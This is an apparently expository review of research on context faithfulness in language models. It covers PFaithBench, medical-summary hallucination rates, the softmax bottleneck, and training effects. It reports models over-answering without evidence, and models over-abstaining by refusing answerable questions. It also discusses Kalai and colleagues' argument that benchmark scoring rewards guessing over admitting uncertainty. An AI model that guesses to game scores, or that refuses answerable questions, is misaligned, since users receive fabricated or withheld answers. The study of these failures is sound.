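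PFaithBench has 3,344 pairs in four sets. The first set has 1,000 questions that require facts from several passages, and Zhang and colleagues made each insufficient context by swapping one necessary passage for an irrelevant one. The second set has 762 questions that each require a single passage. A language model removed the key information from the passage, and two postgraduate students discarded any rewrite that still supported the answer. The last two sets have 791 pairs each and share the same questions. One set has true contexts, and the other has contexts that contradict real-world knowledge, as the museum leaflet did by dating the Moon landing to 1968.

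The prompt told every model to answer only from the context, and to write "I don't know" if the context was insufficient. A judge model then sorted the responses into correct answers (C), wrong answers (W) and abstentions (IDK). If $y^+$ is the response to the sufficient context and $y^-$ the response to the insufficient one, the main measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{over-answering} &= P(y^- \in \{C, W\}) \\
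\text{over-abstention} &= P(y^+ = \text{IDK}) \\
\text{leakage} &= P(y^- = C) \\
\text{strict accuracy} &= P(y^+ = C \ \text{and} \ y^- = \text{IDK})
\end{aligned}$$

A model that answers "1852" from the insufficient passage about schooling is over-answering, and its answer also counts as leakage because the year presumably came from parametric knowledge. A model that answers "1860" instead is over-answering without leakage. A model earns credit for strict accuracy only if it answers "1852" from the sufficient passage and abstains on the insufficient one. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score on the insufficient contexts but a strict accuracy of zero.

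### How often models answer without evidence

Zhang and colleagues count 39 models, of which 27 are distinct. They count 12 of these twice, once with reasoning turned on and once with it off. All 27 have open weights and between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The newest came out in April 2026, and none is among the leading commercial models.

Averaged over the four sets, over-answering was more common than over-abstention in 34 of the 39 cases. Its rate ranged from 12% for Olmo 3 7B to 85% for Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode. But Olmo also declined to answer 48% of the questions when its context was sufficient. Qwen3.5-9B in reasoning mode had the best strict accuracy, at 64%, followed by Gemma 4 31B at 58%.

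Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly from 78% of the sufficient contexts and abstained on 83% of the insufficient ones. If these successes were independent, the model would achieve both in about 65% of pairs, almost exactly the observed share. A model's ability to answer a question from sufficient context is therefore a poor guide to whether it will abstain on the same question when the context is insufficient.

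Zhang and colleagues link over-answering to leakage, which occurred in every model and rose with model size in most families. But leakage accounts for only some of the over-answering, because most over-answers in every family were wrong. The Llama models over-answered 36% of the time on average and gave the reference answer 15% of the time. For the Qwen3.5 models in reasoning mode, the figures were 47% and 7%.

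The leakage measure is also imprecise. It counts lucky guesses, which are more likely when a question offers only two alternatives, and it misses some recalled facts. In the set with false contexts, the reference answer is the false one, so the judge marks a model wrong when it recalls the true answer.

All the models did worse with false contexts, even when the evidence was sufficient. Gemma 4 31B answered 85% of questions correctly from true contexts but only 42% from false ones. Its abstentions rose only from 9% to 13%, while its wrong answers rose from 6% to 45%. Many of these wrong answers were probably factually true but contradicted the context.

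### Reasoning can make over-answering worse

In a reasoning mode, a model writes out its working at greater length before it answers. Turning the mode on raised over-answering in 10 of the 12 models, although the extra steps might be expected to help a model notice that evidence is missing. The table shows six of the 12, including the two exceptions, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each cell gives the percentage with the mode off, then on.

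| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 → 41 | 27 → 6 | 51 → 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 → 56 | 8 → 4 | 52 → 35 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 43 → 42 | 6 → 6 | 38 → 43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 → 17 | 6 → 9 | 53 → 64 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30 → 54 | 6 → 3 | 54 → 35 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 → 57 | 6 → 2 | 55 → 34 |

In return, the mode raised Qwen3-32B's correct answers from sufficient contexts only from 78% to 80%. Qwen3-8B had more mixed results, because the mode also largely stopped it from declining questions that its context answered. Every model had instructions to reason step by step even with the mode off, so these results don't show how the models would do if they answered immediately.

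Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be partly responsible for over-answering in general, because it often rewards correct answers and counts "I don't know" as a mistake. In their own experiments, training on matched pairs of contexts mostly reduced over-answering. Qwen3.5-9B was more cautious with its reasoning mode on, but the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions were less cautious, for reasons that are unclear.

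### Unsupported claims in medical summaries

PFaithBench scores one short answer at a time, but a summary may contain dozens of claims. Bodanki and colleagues studied how a tool from Epic, a patient-record software company, summarizes notes about patients at seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), their automatic detector split each summary into single claims and checked them. It flagged 11.8% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

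The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of claims in a validation test of only 295 claims from five summaries. High agreement is also easy to reach when errors are uncommon. If 12% of claims are hallucinated, a detector that never flags any is right on the other 88%.

The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the notes available for a patient. Yesil Science presents this as ignoring more than 94% of the record. That may be too harsh, since old notes can be repetitive or irrelevant to the current stay. The figure also describes the tool as a whole, and a language model can't use notes that the rest of the software never gives it. Regenerating a summary often changed its content, which is a more direct sign of trouble. Only 38% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. Unless new notes had arrived in the meantime, the context didn't cause those changes.

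Two other studies of medical summaries report very different rates. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined summaries that GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote of 100 emergency visits. TechTarget describes a study in which physicians gave feedback on 100 hospital discharge summaries drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Source | System | What the rate counts | Rate |
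|---|---|---|---|
| Yesil Science | Epic's tool | Claims that an automatic detector flagged | 11.8% |
| Kornblith | GPT-4 | Summaries with a hallucination | 42% |
| TechTarget | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summaries in which physicians noted a hallucination | 2% |

GPT-4's 42% and the 12% for Epic's tool aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of summaries and the second is a share of claims. If a summary contains 60 claims, and each has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. GPT-4's rate per claim could therefore have been far below the 12% for Epic's tool.

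The rates also depend on how closely someone looks for errors. A detector checked Epic's summaries claim by claim. The physicians in the discharge study gave safety feedback on drafts they could use in their own documentation, and may not have compared every statement with the record.

Studies also define hallucination differently. Kornblith counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations and found inaccuracies in 10% of GPT-4's summaries. The physicians in the discharge study noted inaccuracies in 20% of summaries, ten times as many as hallucinations. A misstated dose might count as an inaccuracy here, but it would be an intrinsic hallucination in Ji and colleagues' scheme. PFaithBench measures over-answering on contexts that lack the answer by design, so its rates would overstate the share of unsupported answers in a system whose documents usually contain what people ask about.

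These hallucination rates exclude omissions, although leaving out an important part of the record is also a failure to use the context. A summary that copied one sentence from a patient's notes would contain no hallucinations but would be nearly useless. Kornblith found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries omitted clinically relevant information. Omissions were the most common specific error in the discharge study, where physicians noted them in 25% of summaries.

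## Does the output layer limit what the context can change?

The softmax bottleneck arises because the hidden state usually has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. In a 2-billion-parameter model trained in 2026, the hidden state's 4,096 numbers had to determine the scores of 49,152 tokens. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) first described the problem in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. If they are right about its importance, a model could extract everything relevant from a document and still predict the wrong words, and neither better attention nor a longer context window would help.

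### The rank argument

As a simple example, suppose the hidden state is one number, $h$, and the vocabulary has three words. The output layer multiplies $h$ by 0 to score "sun", by 1 to score "rain" and by 2 to score "snow". Since the softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities, a context that makes "rain" three times as probable as "sun" must make "snow" nine times as probable as "sun". The most probable word is "snow" if $h$ is positive and "sun" if $h$ is negative, so no context can make "rain" more probable than both other words. A second number in the hidden state would remove this restriction, but adding more words to the vocabulary could bring it back.

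Yang and colleagues put this in general terms with a table that has a row for each of $N$ contexts and a column for each of $M$ tokens. Each cell of the table, $A$, contains the logarithm of the true probability of that token after that context. A model produces its own version of the table. If $H$ stacks the hidden states for all the contexts, each with $d$ numbers, and $E$ is the output layer, then

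$$\log P_{\text{model}} = HE^\top - z\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The second term subtracts one constant from each row, which makes the probabilities in that row sum to one. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Every row of $HE^\top$ is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns of $E$, so its rank is at most $d$. The constants can add one more, which gives

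$$\operatorname{rank}(\log P_{\text{model}}) \le d + 1$$

If the rank of $A$ is greater than $d+1$, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context, no matter how large the rest of the network is or how long it trains.

The rank of $A$ is unknown because it depends on the true probabilities, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues suspected that it is high because small differences in context can change a prediction in many ways. For instance, "North" often precedes "Korea" in international news but rarely does in a textbook on US history. If the rank were low, every prediction in the language would be a weighted sum of a few hundred basic patterns, and they couldn't think of a linguistic concept that fits such patterns. Their intuition is reasonable, but a high rank wouldn't tell us much about the size of the errors. Rank counts every departure from a simple pattern, however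 tiny, so a table of low rank can closely approximate one of very high rank.

### Mixing several predictions

Their remedy, the mixture of softmaxes, computes $K$ hidden states for each context, makes a separate prediction from each, and takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_{c,k}\, \frac{\exp(h_{c,k}^\top e_w)}{\sum_{v}\exp(h_{c,k}^\top e_v)}$$

The weights $\pi_{c,k}$ also depend on the context. The logarithm of an average of probabilities isn't a weighted sum of scores, so the bound on the rank no longer applies. As a control, Yang and colleagues built a "mixture of contexts", which averages the hidden states before the softmax. This leaves a single hidden state, so the original bound still applies.

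They tested recurrent networks of similar size on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

| Output layer | Dimensions | Measured rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 400 | 400 | 58.95 |
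| Mixture of contexts | 280 | 280 | 57.55 |
| Mixture of 15 softmaxes | 280 | 9,981 | 55.97 |

Perplexity also fell from 58.62 to 55.97 as the number of softmaxes rose from 3 to 15 and the rank from 6,467 to 9,981. The mixture did not help when the networks predicted characters instead of words. The theory predicts this, because an alphabet is much smaller than the hidden state. The main drawback was that training usually took two to three times as long.

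Yang and colleagues measured how much predictions differed between pairs of contexts, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average was 4.76 for the standard softmax and 5.28 for the mixture of softmaxes, so the mixture's predictions varied more with the context. They also give examples where this variation improved the predictions. One passage discusses Poland and the Soviet Union and then continues "as the days go by the south". The mixture of softmaxes ranked "africa" and "african" first, while the mixture of contexts predicted the end of the sentence. But they had searched for cases where their method did better, so the examples don't show how often it does.

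Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021) also disputed the supposed strong link between higher rank and better performance, based on extensive experiments with several of these output layers in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*. Mixtures may therefore help for a different or narrower reason.

### Why a model may be unable to choose between "king" and "woman"

*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) offers a narrower reason. In its example, a jester debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first, and the text continues "the jester decided on the". A good model should divide nearly all the next-word probability between "king" and "woman".

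The difficulty comes from the rows of the output layer, which are the output embeddings of the words. Contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, so training makes the difference between the first two embeddings similar to the difference between the other two. If the differences are exactly equal, the four embeddings form a parallelogram:

$$e_{\text{king}} + e_{\text{woman}} = e_{\text{queen}} + e_{\text{man}}$$

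Multiplying both sides by any hidden state shows that the scores of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as the scores of "queen" and "man". Taking exponentials and dividing both sides by the square of the softmax denominator then gives

$$P(\text{king})\,P(\text{woman}) = P(\text{queen})\,P(\text{man})$$

This holds for every context and for a hidden state of any size. Suppose a model gave "king" and "woman" 0.49 each, so that their product was about 0.24. Only 0.02 would remain for "queen" and "man", and their product could be at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is too small to equal 0.24. If "king" and "woman" have equal probabilities, each can have at most 0.25, and "queen" and "man" then also have 0.25 each. The model can give one of the two correct words a higher probability, but if "king" gets 0.90, "woman" can get no more than about 0.003.

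The output layer could therefore cause a hallucination even in a model that had processed its context correctly. If "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" each have a probability of 0.25, a program that draws the next word at random would write "queen" or "man" half the time, although the prompt mentions only the woman and the king.

In practice the embeddings form only an approximate parallelogram. If $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two sides of the first equation, then

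$$\frac{P(\text{king})\,P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{queen})\,P(\text{man})} = \exp(h^\top \varepsilon)$$

The model can then separate the pairs, but only by making the hidden state large in the direction of $\varepsilon$. In one of Chang and McCallum's illustrations, $\varepsilon$ has a length of at most 0.01 and the hidden state a length of at most 20, so the ratio can't exceed exp(0.2), or about 1.2. A large ratio needs a larger $\varepsilon$, and training must also find a hidden state that uses it.

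To see whether the problem occurs in a real model, they filled sentence templates with pairs of words from such parallelograms and trained GPT-2 Small to predict the last word. They kept the output embeddings fixed and tested the model on pairs it hadn't seen in training. Some pairs were diagonals of the parallelogram, such as "king" and "woman", and others were edges, such as "king" and "queen". Only the diagonals should cause trouble. A mixture of three softmaxes lowered perplexity more on the diagonals (from 2.30 to 1.75) than on the edges (from 2.11 to 1.87), which supports the geometric explanation. But the effect varied with the type of word, and on diagonals made of family words, the category closest to the jester example, perplexity fell only from 2.95 to 2.82.

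Another of their examples mentions visits to Paris and Germany and asks which the writer loves more. With its standard output layer, GPT-2 gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893, "France" 0.045 and "Germany" 0.033. As the theory predicts, France, which the prompt never mentions, outranked Germany, one of the two correct answers. But the parallelogram is far from exact here. If it were exact, "Berlin" would need a probability of about 0.65, and only 0.029 remained for all other words.

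Chang and McCallum's improved mixture, multi-facet softmax, draws on several earlier hidden states and uses different vectors for different parts of the vocabulary. It changed the probabilities to 0.544 for "Paris", 0.389 for "Germany" and 0.064 for "France". The two supported answers are much better balanced, but the unsupported "France" became slightly more probable, so repairing the distribution doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination.

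On ordinary web text, the improved mixture lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity by 2.3%, from 18.72 to 18.29, and the larger GPT-2 Medium's by 1.6%. The gains were several times larger in the most ambiguous contexts, so the constraint seems to matter mainly for a minority of predictions.

### What the layer can still express

Some words, like "rain" in the three-word example, might be unable to rank first in any context. This happens when a word's embedding lies inside the shape formed by the other embeddings, because some word at a corner then always scores at least as high. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched for such tokens in 7 language models and 143 translation models. They first used a fast algorithm to look for a hidden state that ranks a given token first. If it found none, they used a slower,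 exact algorithm to determine whether one exists.

Every token in the language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, could be the top prediction. Thirteen translation models had tokens that could never be, but most of these were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were recognizable word stems, and both were rare and could be replaced with other tokens. The result rules out the simplest complaint, that the layer prevents an ordinary word from ever being the top prediction. It doesn't rule out the jester's problem, because "king" and "woman" can each be the top prediction even if they can't both be the top predictions at once. Grivas and colleagues also point out that the hidden state needed to put a token first can exist and still be hard for a network to learn to produce.

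A model can give the most probable token the right probability even if the hidden state has only two numbers. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove this in *Lost in Backpropagation* by placing the token embeddings at different points on a circle. A hidden state that points towards one embedding gives that token the highest score. Lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability smoothly from an equal share among all tokens towards 1, so some length gives the right value. The probabilities of the other tokens may still be wrong.

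Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend this from one token to many. They prove that even an output layer with random values can give accurate probabilities to a rather large number of top tokens, and they support the proof with tests on random and trained layers. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained layer can specify. Their result is compatible with the jester example, because the embeddings in a random layer are very unlikely to form a parallelogram, whereas training on language tends to create them. But it suggests that such cases are exceptions. The result applies less to the thousands of improbable tokens below the top ones, any of which a model may occasionally produce if it samples at random.

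*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tests more directly, on real text, how much the layer's limit matters. Izzo took about 84,000 strings of various lengths and frequencies from the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, and counted how often each token followed each string in the collection. He then looked for the best approximation to these distributions that an output layer could produce with 2,560 dimensions, as in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The procedure could choose any hidden state for each string, so the output layer was the only constraint.

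This approximation was far closer to the observed distributions than any of the trained models, including one with 12 billion parameters, so the output layer accounts for little of the models' error on these strings. The result also contradicts Yang and colleagues' view that a layer with so few dimensions can't model how language depends on context, at least for this sample.

The sample is small compared with training, though, where the models made about 300 billion predictions. A table with fewer rows is easier to approximate, and one with 2,560 rows or fewer can't exceed the rank limit. Izzo's table had about 33 times that many rows, so the close fit wasn't guaranteed, but we don't know whether the fit would stay close with many more strings. The comparison also somewhat favors the approximation, which could fit random quirks in the counts. A model can't be expected to reproduce those quirks,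 because it has to compute its hidden states from the text.

### A bottleneck in training

Godey and Artzi argue that the layer does its main harm during training. After each prediction, training calculates the gradient, which records how the error would change if each token's score changed. For the correct token, the gradient is its predicted probability minus one, and for every other token it is just the predicted probability. If a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "all" is correct, training pushes its score up with a force of 0.56 and pushes "the", at 0.33, down with a force of 0.33. This gives one number per token. To adjust the earlier layers, training has to convert these into one number per dimension of the hidden state:

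$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = E^\top (p - y)$$

Here $p$ contains the predicted probabilities, and $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The multiplication removes any part of the gradient that corresponds to a pattern of scores the hidden state can't produce.

In models from five families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the part of the gradient that disappeared had 95% to 99% of the full gradient's length. The surviving part still had roughly 10% to 30%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because the two parts are at right angles, like the short sides of a right triangle. The surviving part is also the correct gradient for the hidden state, because the lost part consists of changes that no adjustment of the hidden state could make. The size of the lost part therefore doesn't by itself show how much losing it slows learning.

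Godey and Artzi measured the effect on learning by training eight 2-billion-parameter models. All had the same internal layers, but each model's output layer passed its input through a channel of a different width, from 32 to 4,096 dimensions. The model with the widest channel needed a sixteenth of the training text to reach the final error of the model with the narrowest. However, a 32-dimension channel is much narrower than any in an ordinary model of this size, and doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 raised a weighted average of benchmark scores by only about half a point. Narrowing the channel also limits which distributions a model can express, so the experiment can't show which of the two effects slowed training.

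To separate them, Godey and Artzi invented a language called SpamLang, in which every text consists of one symbol repeated to the end. A model only has to copy the previous symbol, so the task tests almost only context dependency. By the circle argument, the output layer can express the right answer for a vocabulary of any size. Godey and Artzi trained a small model with a 576-dimensional hidden state on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. It learned the smaller vocabularies well. With 32,768 symbols, it kept returning to the first symbol but mixed in others. At the largest size, no learning rate they tried worked, and in a printed sample the first symbol never appeared again.

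They attribute the failure to the compressed gradient and note that even in the largest vocabulary each symbol occurred about 300 times. But a SpamLang text is 64 symbols long, so those 300 occurrences came from only about five texts, compared with about 625 texts per symbol in the smallest vocabulary. Having so few texts per symbol could explain some of the failure, and a fairer test would keep that number the same across vocabulary sizes. The experiment still shows that a model can fail to learn a dependency that its output layer can express.

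A mixture of softmaxes wouldn't solve this problem, because the gradient still passes back into a hidden state of the same size. Godey and Artzi tried several other remedies, including an extra training objective that penalized the mismatch, and all of them slowed learning.

### Evidence on hallucination itself

None of these experiments measured hallucination. Chang and McCallum mention it only in their closing remarks on broader impact, where they suggest the bottleneck might cause it. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring it by testing modified output layers on summaries.

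Their simplest modification replaces the single hidden state with two vectors, one to score words that already occur in the context and one to score all other words. In the jester example, "king" and "woman" then get their scores from a different vector than "queen" and "man", so the two products no longer have to be equal. The change lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity on Wikipedia from 24.08 to 23.56, compared with 23.82 for a mixture of softmaxes. Pointer networks, an older method that copies words by attending to earlier hidden states, did about as well, at 23.66. Chang and colleagues conclude that pointer networks help mainly by relieving the bottleneck, and that attending to earlier text contributes little.

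Combining several such changes raised the FactCC scores of T5-Small, a small summarization model, by 2 points on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. In a separate text-completion task, GPT-2 copied more proper nouns from the context. These results suggest better faithfulness, but they don't show that the bottleneck caused hallucinations, because the modified layers make copying easier and, as Durmus and colleagues found, FactCC scores tend to be higher for text that copies more. A fair test would compare the modified models with a standard model that copies equally often. The benefits were greatest in smaller models, although Chang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 still showed signs of the bottleneck.

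*Copy-Paste Language Models* still lists the bottleneck as a partial limit on what models can express in practice, and the parallelogram plausibly explains one kind of error.

That 2026 paper cites both Grivas and colleagues and Basri and Jacobs in support, although their results suggest that the limit is mild. The parallelogram error can occur only when the context leaves at least two continuations open and the embedding of an unsupported word interferes with them. Many hallucinations don't meet those conditions. When a model summarizing the museum leaflet writes 1969 instead of 1968, for example, the context supports only one answer, and an ordinary output layer can give that answer nearly all the probability. The error must come from how the model computes its hidden state, which depends on how training has taught it to use its input.

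## How does training teach a model to neglect its input?

A model is usually trained in several stages, each of which can weaken its use of context. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of examples, such as articles with summaries or instructions with good answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

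### Summaries that say more than the article

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning both use maximum likelihood, adjusting the weights to make the training text as probable as possible. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

The BBC's summary of the article on the London mayoral candidate gave an election year that the article lacks. Suppose a training set has many such articles, and 60% of their reference summaries add a year in this way. If a model adds a year with probability $q$, its average loss on that choice is

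$$L(q) = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

A faithful model that almost never adds a year ($q = 0.01$) has a loss of 2.77. The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, where it is 0.67. Training therefore pushes the model to add unsupported years as often as the journalists did.

The model must also predict which year to add. If its context and stored knowledge leave three years equally likely, the loss is lowest when it gives each a third of the probability. Two thirds of the added years will then be wrong, so 40% of all summaries will contain a false date, even though the model has fitted its training data as well as it can. A model that has stored the right year from pretraining will avoid the false dates, but its summaries will still be unfaithful, and training will have strengthened its tendency to answer from memory.

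This plausibly explains why the systems trained on XSum added unsupported material about as often as the journalists did but usually got it wrong.

### Words that need little context

Even perfectly matched training texts give a model only a weak incentive to use distant context, because most words can be predicted from the words near them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind", or "his mind" if the sentence begins with "He". A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, sees only "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time if the two openings are equally common. But the pronoun is the only word in the ending that depends on the opening, and "mind" is easy to predict from the words just before it.

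The incentive to use distant context gets weaker as the words that depend on it get rarer. Suppose one token in 100 depends on a distant passage, and using that passage would raise the token's probability from 0.5 to 1. This would lower the loss on that token by 0.69, but the average loss by only 0.007. Raising the probability of each of the other 99 tokens by 0.7% would lower the average loss by about the same amount. Early in training, when a model can still improve its local predictions a lot, those improvements will account for most of the drop in loss.

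This arithmetic suggests that models are slow to learn to use distant context, but it doesn't imply that they never learn. As predictions from nearby text approach their limit of accuracy, the tokens that depend on distant text make up more of the remaining loss.

During training, the model also sees part of each answer, because it predicts every token from the human-written tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an instruction to list the top five goalscorers from a country named in the context. After the first player's name, the model can infer the country from the answer so far and no longer needs the context. Teacher forcing also creates exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use, when the model has to continue from its own words.

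### Reliance on context rises, then falls

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Goyal and colleagues found that it strengthens a model's use of context only at first, even though many instructions come with a document or table. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during tuning with contexts that contradicted the models' stored knowledge.

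They used three main tests. One altered the biographies of 500 real people, and another contained 400 questions about invented world events. The third required unusual endings to famous sayings, such as a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy". When they tuned Llama 2 on the dataset TULU, the share of answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising long after this share began to fall, so a developer watching only those benchmarks would have missed the problem. The same rise and fall occurred with every model and dataset they tested.

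Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the training data. Removing examples that mentioned countries or capitals didn't stop the decline on questions about capitals, so the model wasn't simply memorizing facts that contradicted the test. Keeping only the roughly 30% of examples that came with a context didn't stop the decline either, which counts against the idea that such examples were too rare. But the decline nearly disappeared when they removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context.

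The proposed explanation is that some training contexts are redundant. Suppose one context states that Emmy loved playing the violin, another states the same of Einstein, and the model is asked which instrument each played. The model needs the context to answer about Emmy, but may have learned the answer about Einstein before tuning. Early in tuning, questions like Emmy's have the higher loss, so they dominate the updates and shift attention towards the context. Once the model answers them well, questions like Einstein's account for more of each update. The model can further lower its loss on those questions by using what it learned before tuning, which shifts attention back to the name in the question.

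Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer. In Llama 2, attention to the context also rose and then fell, though they don't claim this caused the change in the model's answers. The filtering experiment is the stronger evidence for large models, because it changed the proposed cause and the decline largely went away.

### What later comparisons found

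*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer base models, which had only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions. It presented each false fact either as a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or as a coherent passage with supporting detail. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model followed the false context, before and after tuning.

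| Model | Single sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 → 26.3 | 98.3 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 → 22.0 | 100 → 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 → 36.9 | 99.7 → 99.2 |

Tuning greatly reduced the models' reliance on a bare false sentence but had little effect when the context was a convincing passage. Tuned models therefore do lose context dependency, but less broadly than Goyal and colleagues' results might suggest. Pandere and colleagues regard rejecting the bare sentence as sensible caution, which is right if the user wants the truth about Messi, but it is a faithfulness error if the user asks what the text says. The study compared only finished models, so it can't show whether reliance on context rose before it fell.

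*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) suggests another cause. Few examples in the three instruction datasets it examined depended on earlier context, so models may learn to give less weight to the user's text. It also reports that tuned models lost some of their ability to use the context when their input was in the chat format, which labels each part as the user's or the assistant's. Goyal and colleagues found that keeping only examples with a context didn't prevent the decline. The two papers' findings may both reflect a shortage of examples that require the context, since an example can include a context without depending on it, as the Einstein question does.

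### Useful contexts have the opposite effect

Training can also make a model rely on its context more. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on questions in health, law, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were from the question's field. The models trained with more relevant documents did better when tested with helpful documents, but worse when tested with no documents or with documents that supported a wrong answer.

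A model that can find the answer in a document has less need to store it in its weights. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that a longer context can't increase the minimum amount of information a model must store to reach a given error rate, because the model could ignore the extra text. The experiment suggests that training moves toward this minimum, though the proof doesn't show that training reaches it. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise found that tuning with supplied documents made models rely more on those documents and less on knowledge stored in their weights.

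These results, together with Goyal and colleagues' filtering experiment, suggest that the amount of context in the training data matters less than whether the model needs that context to predict the answer.

Uzunoglu and colleagues treat following a misleading document as a weakness, although a faithful summarizer has to do that. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports a more serious drawback. Fine-tuning the chatbot Vicuna-7B on context-dependent tasks made it more faithful but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The scores also fell when only answers of similar length were compared, so brevity wasn't the whole reason.

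### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning can also encourage a model to make up facts when there is no source document. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained Google's PaLM 2-S model to answer factual questions from memory. Before training, they prompted the model repeatedly with each question and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. One unknown fact was that Benedict is in Hubbard County. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

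The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. Over 50 passes it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions dropped. A linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

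Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, $u$ is the same share for unknown facts, and accuracy is a percentage. Learning unknown facts that make up 10% of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know made it fail on facts it had known. In the most extreme case, after 50 passes through a training set of only such unknown facts, it correctly answered just 56% of test questions of the kind it had always got right before fine-tuning. With a training set of only facts it knew well, the figure was 98%. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

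XSum's reference summaries may teach a similar habit. In both cases, the training answer contains information that the model can't get from its input or its memory, and the loss falls only if the model produces it anyway. But Gekhman and colleagues tested one model and gave it no documents, so their experiment measured factuality and doesn't show how the habit affects faithfulness. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a result more closely related to context. After models learned new facts, the names in the answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

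### Scores that reward guessing

A model could avoid many of these errors by admitting when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever $p > 0$. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

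They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero, but an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, an error loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Under the usual scoring, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.6.

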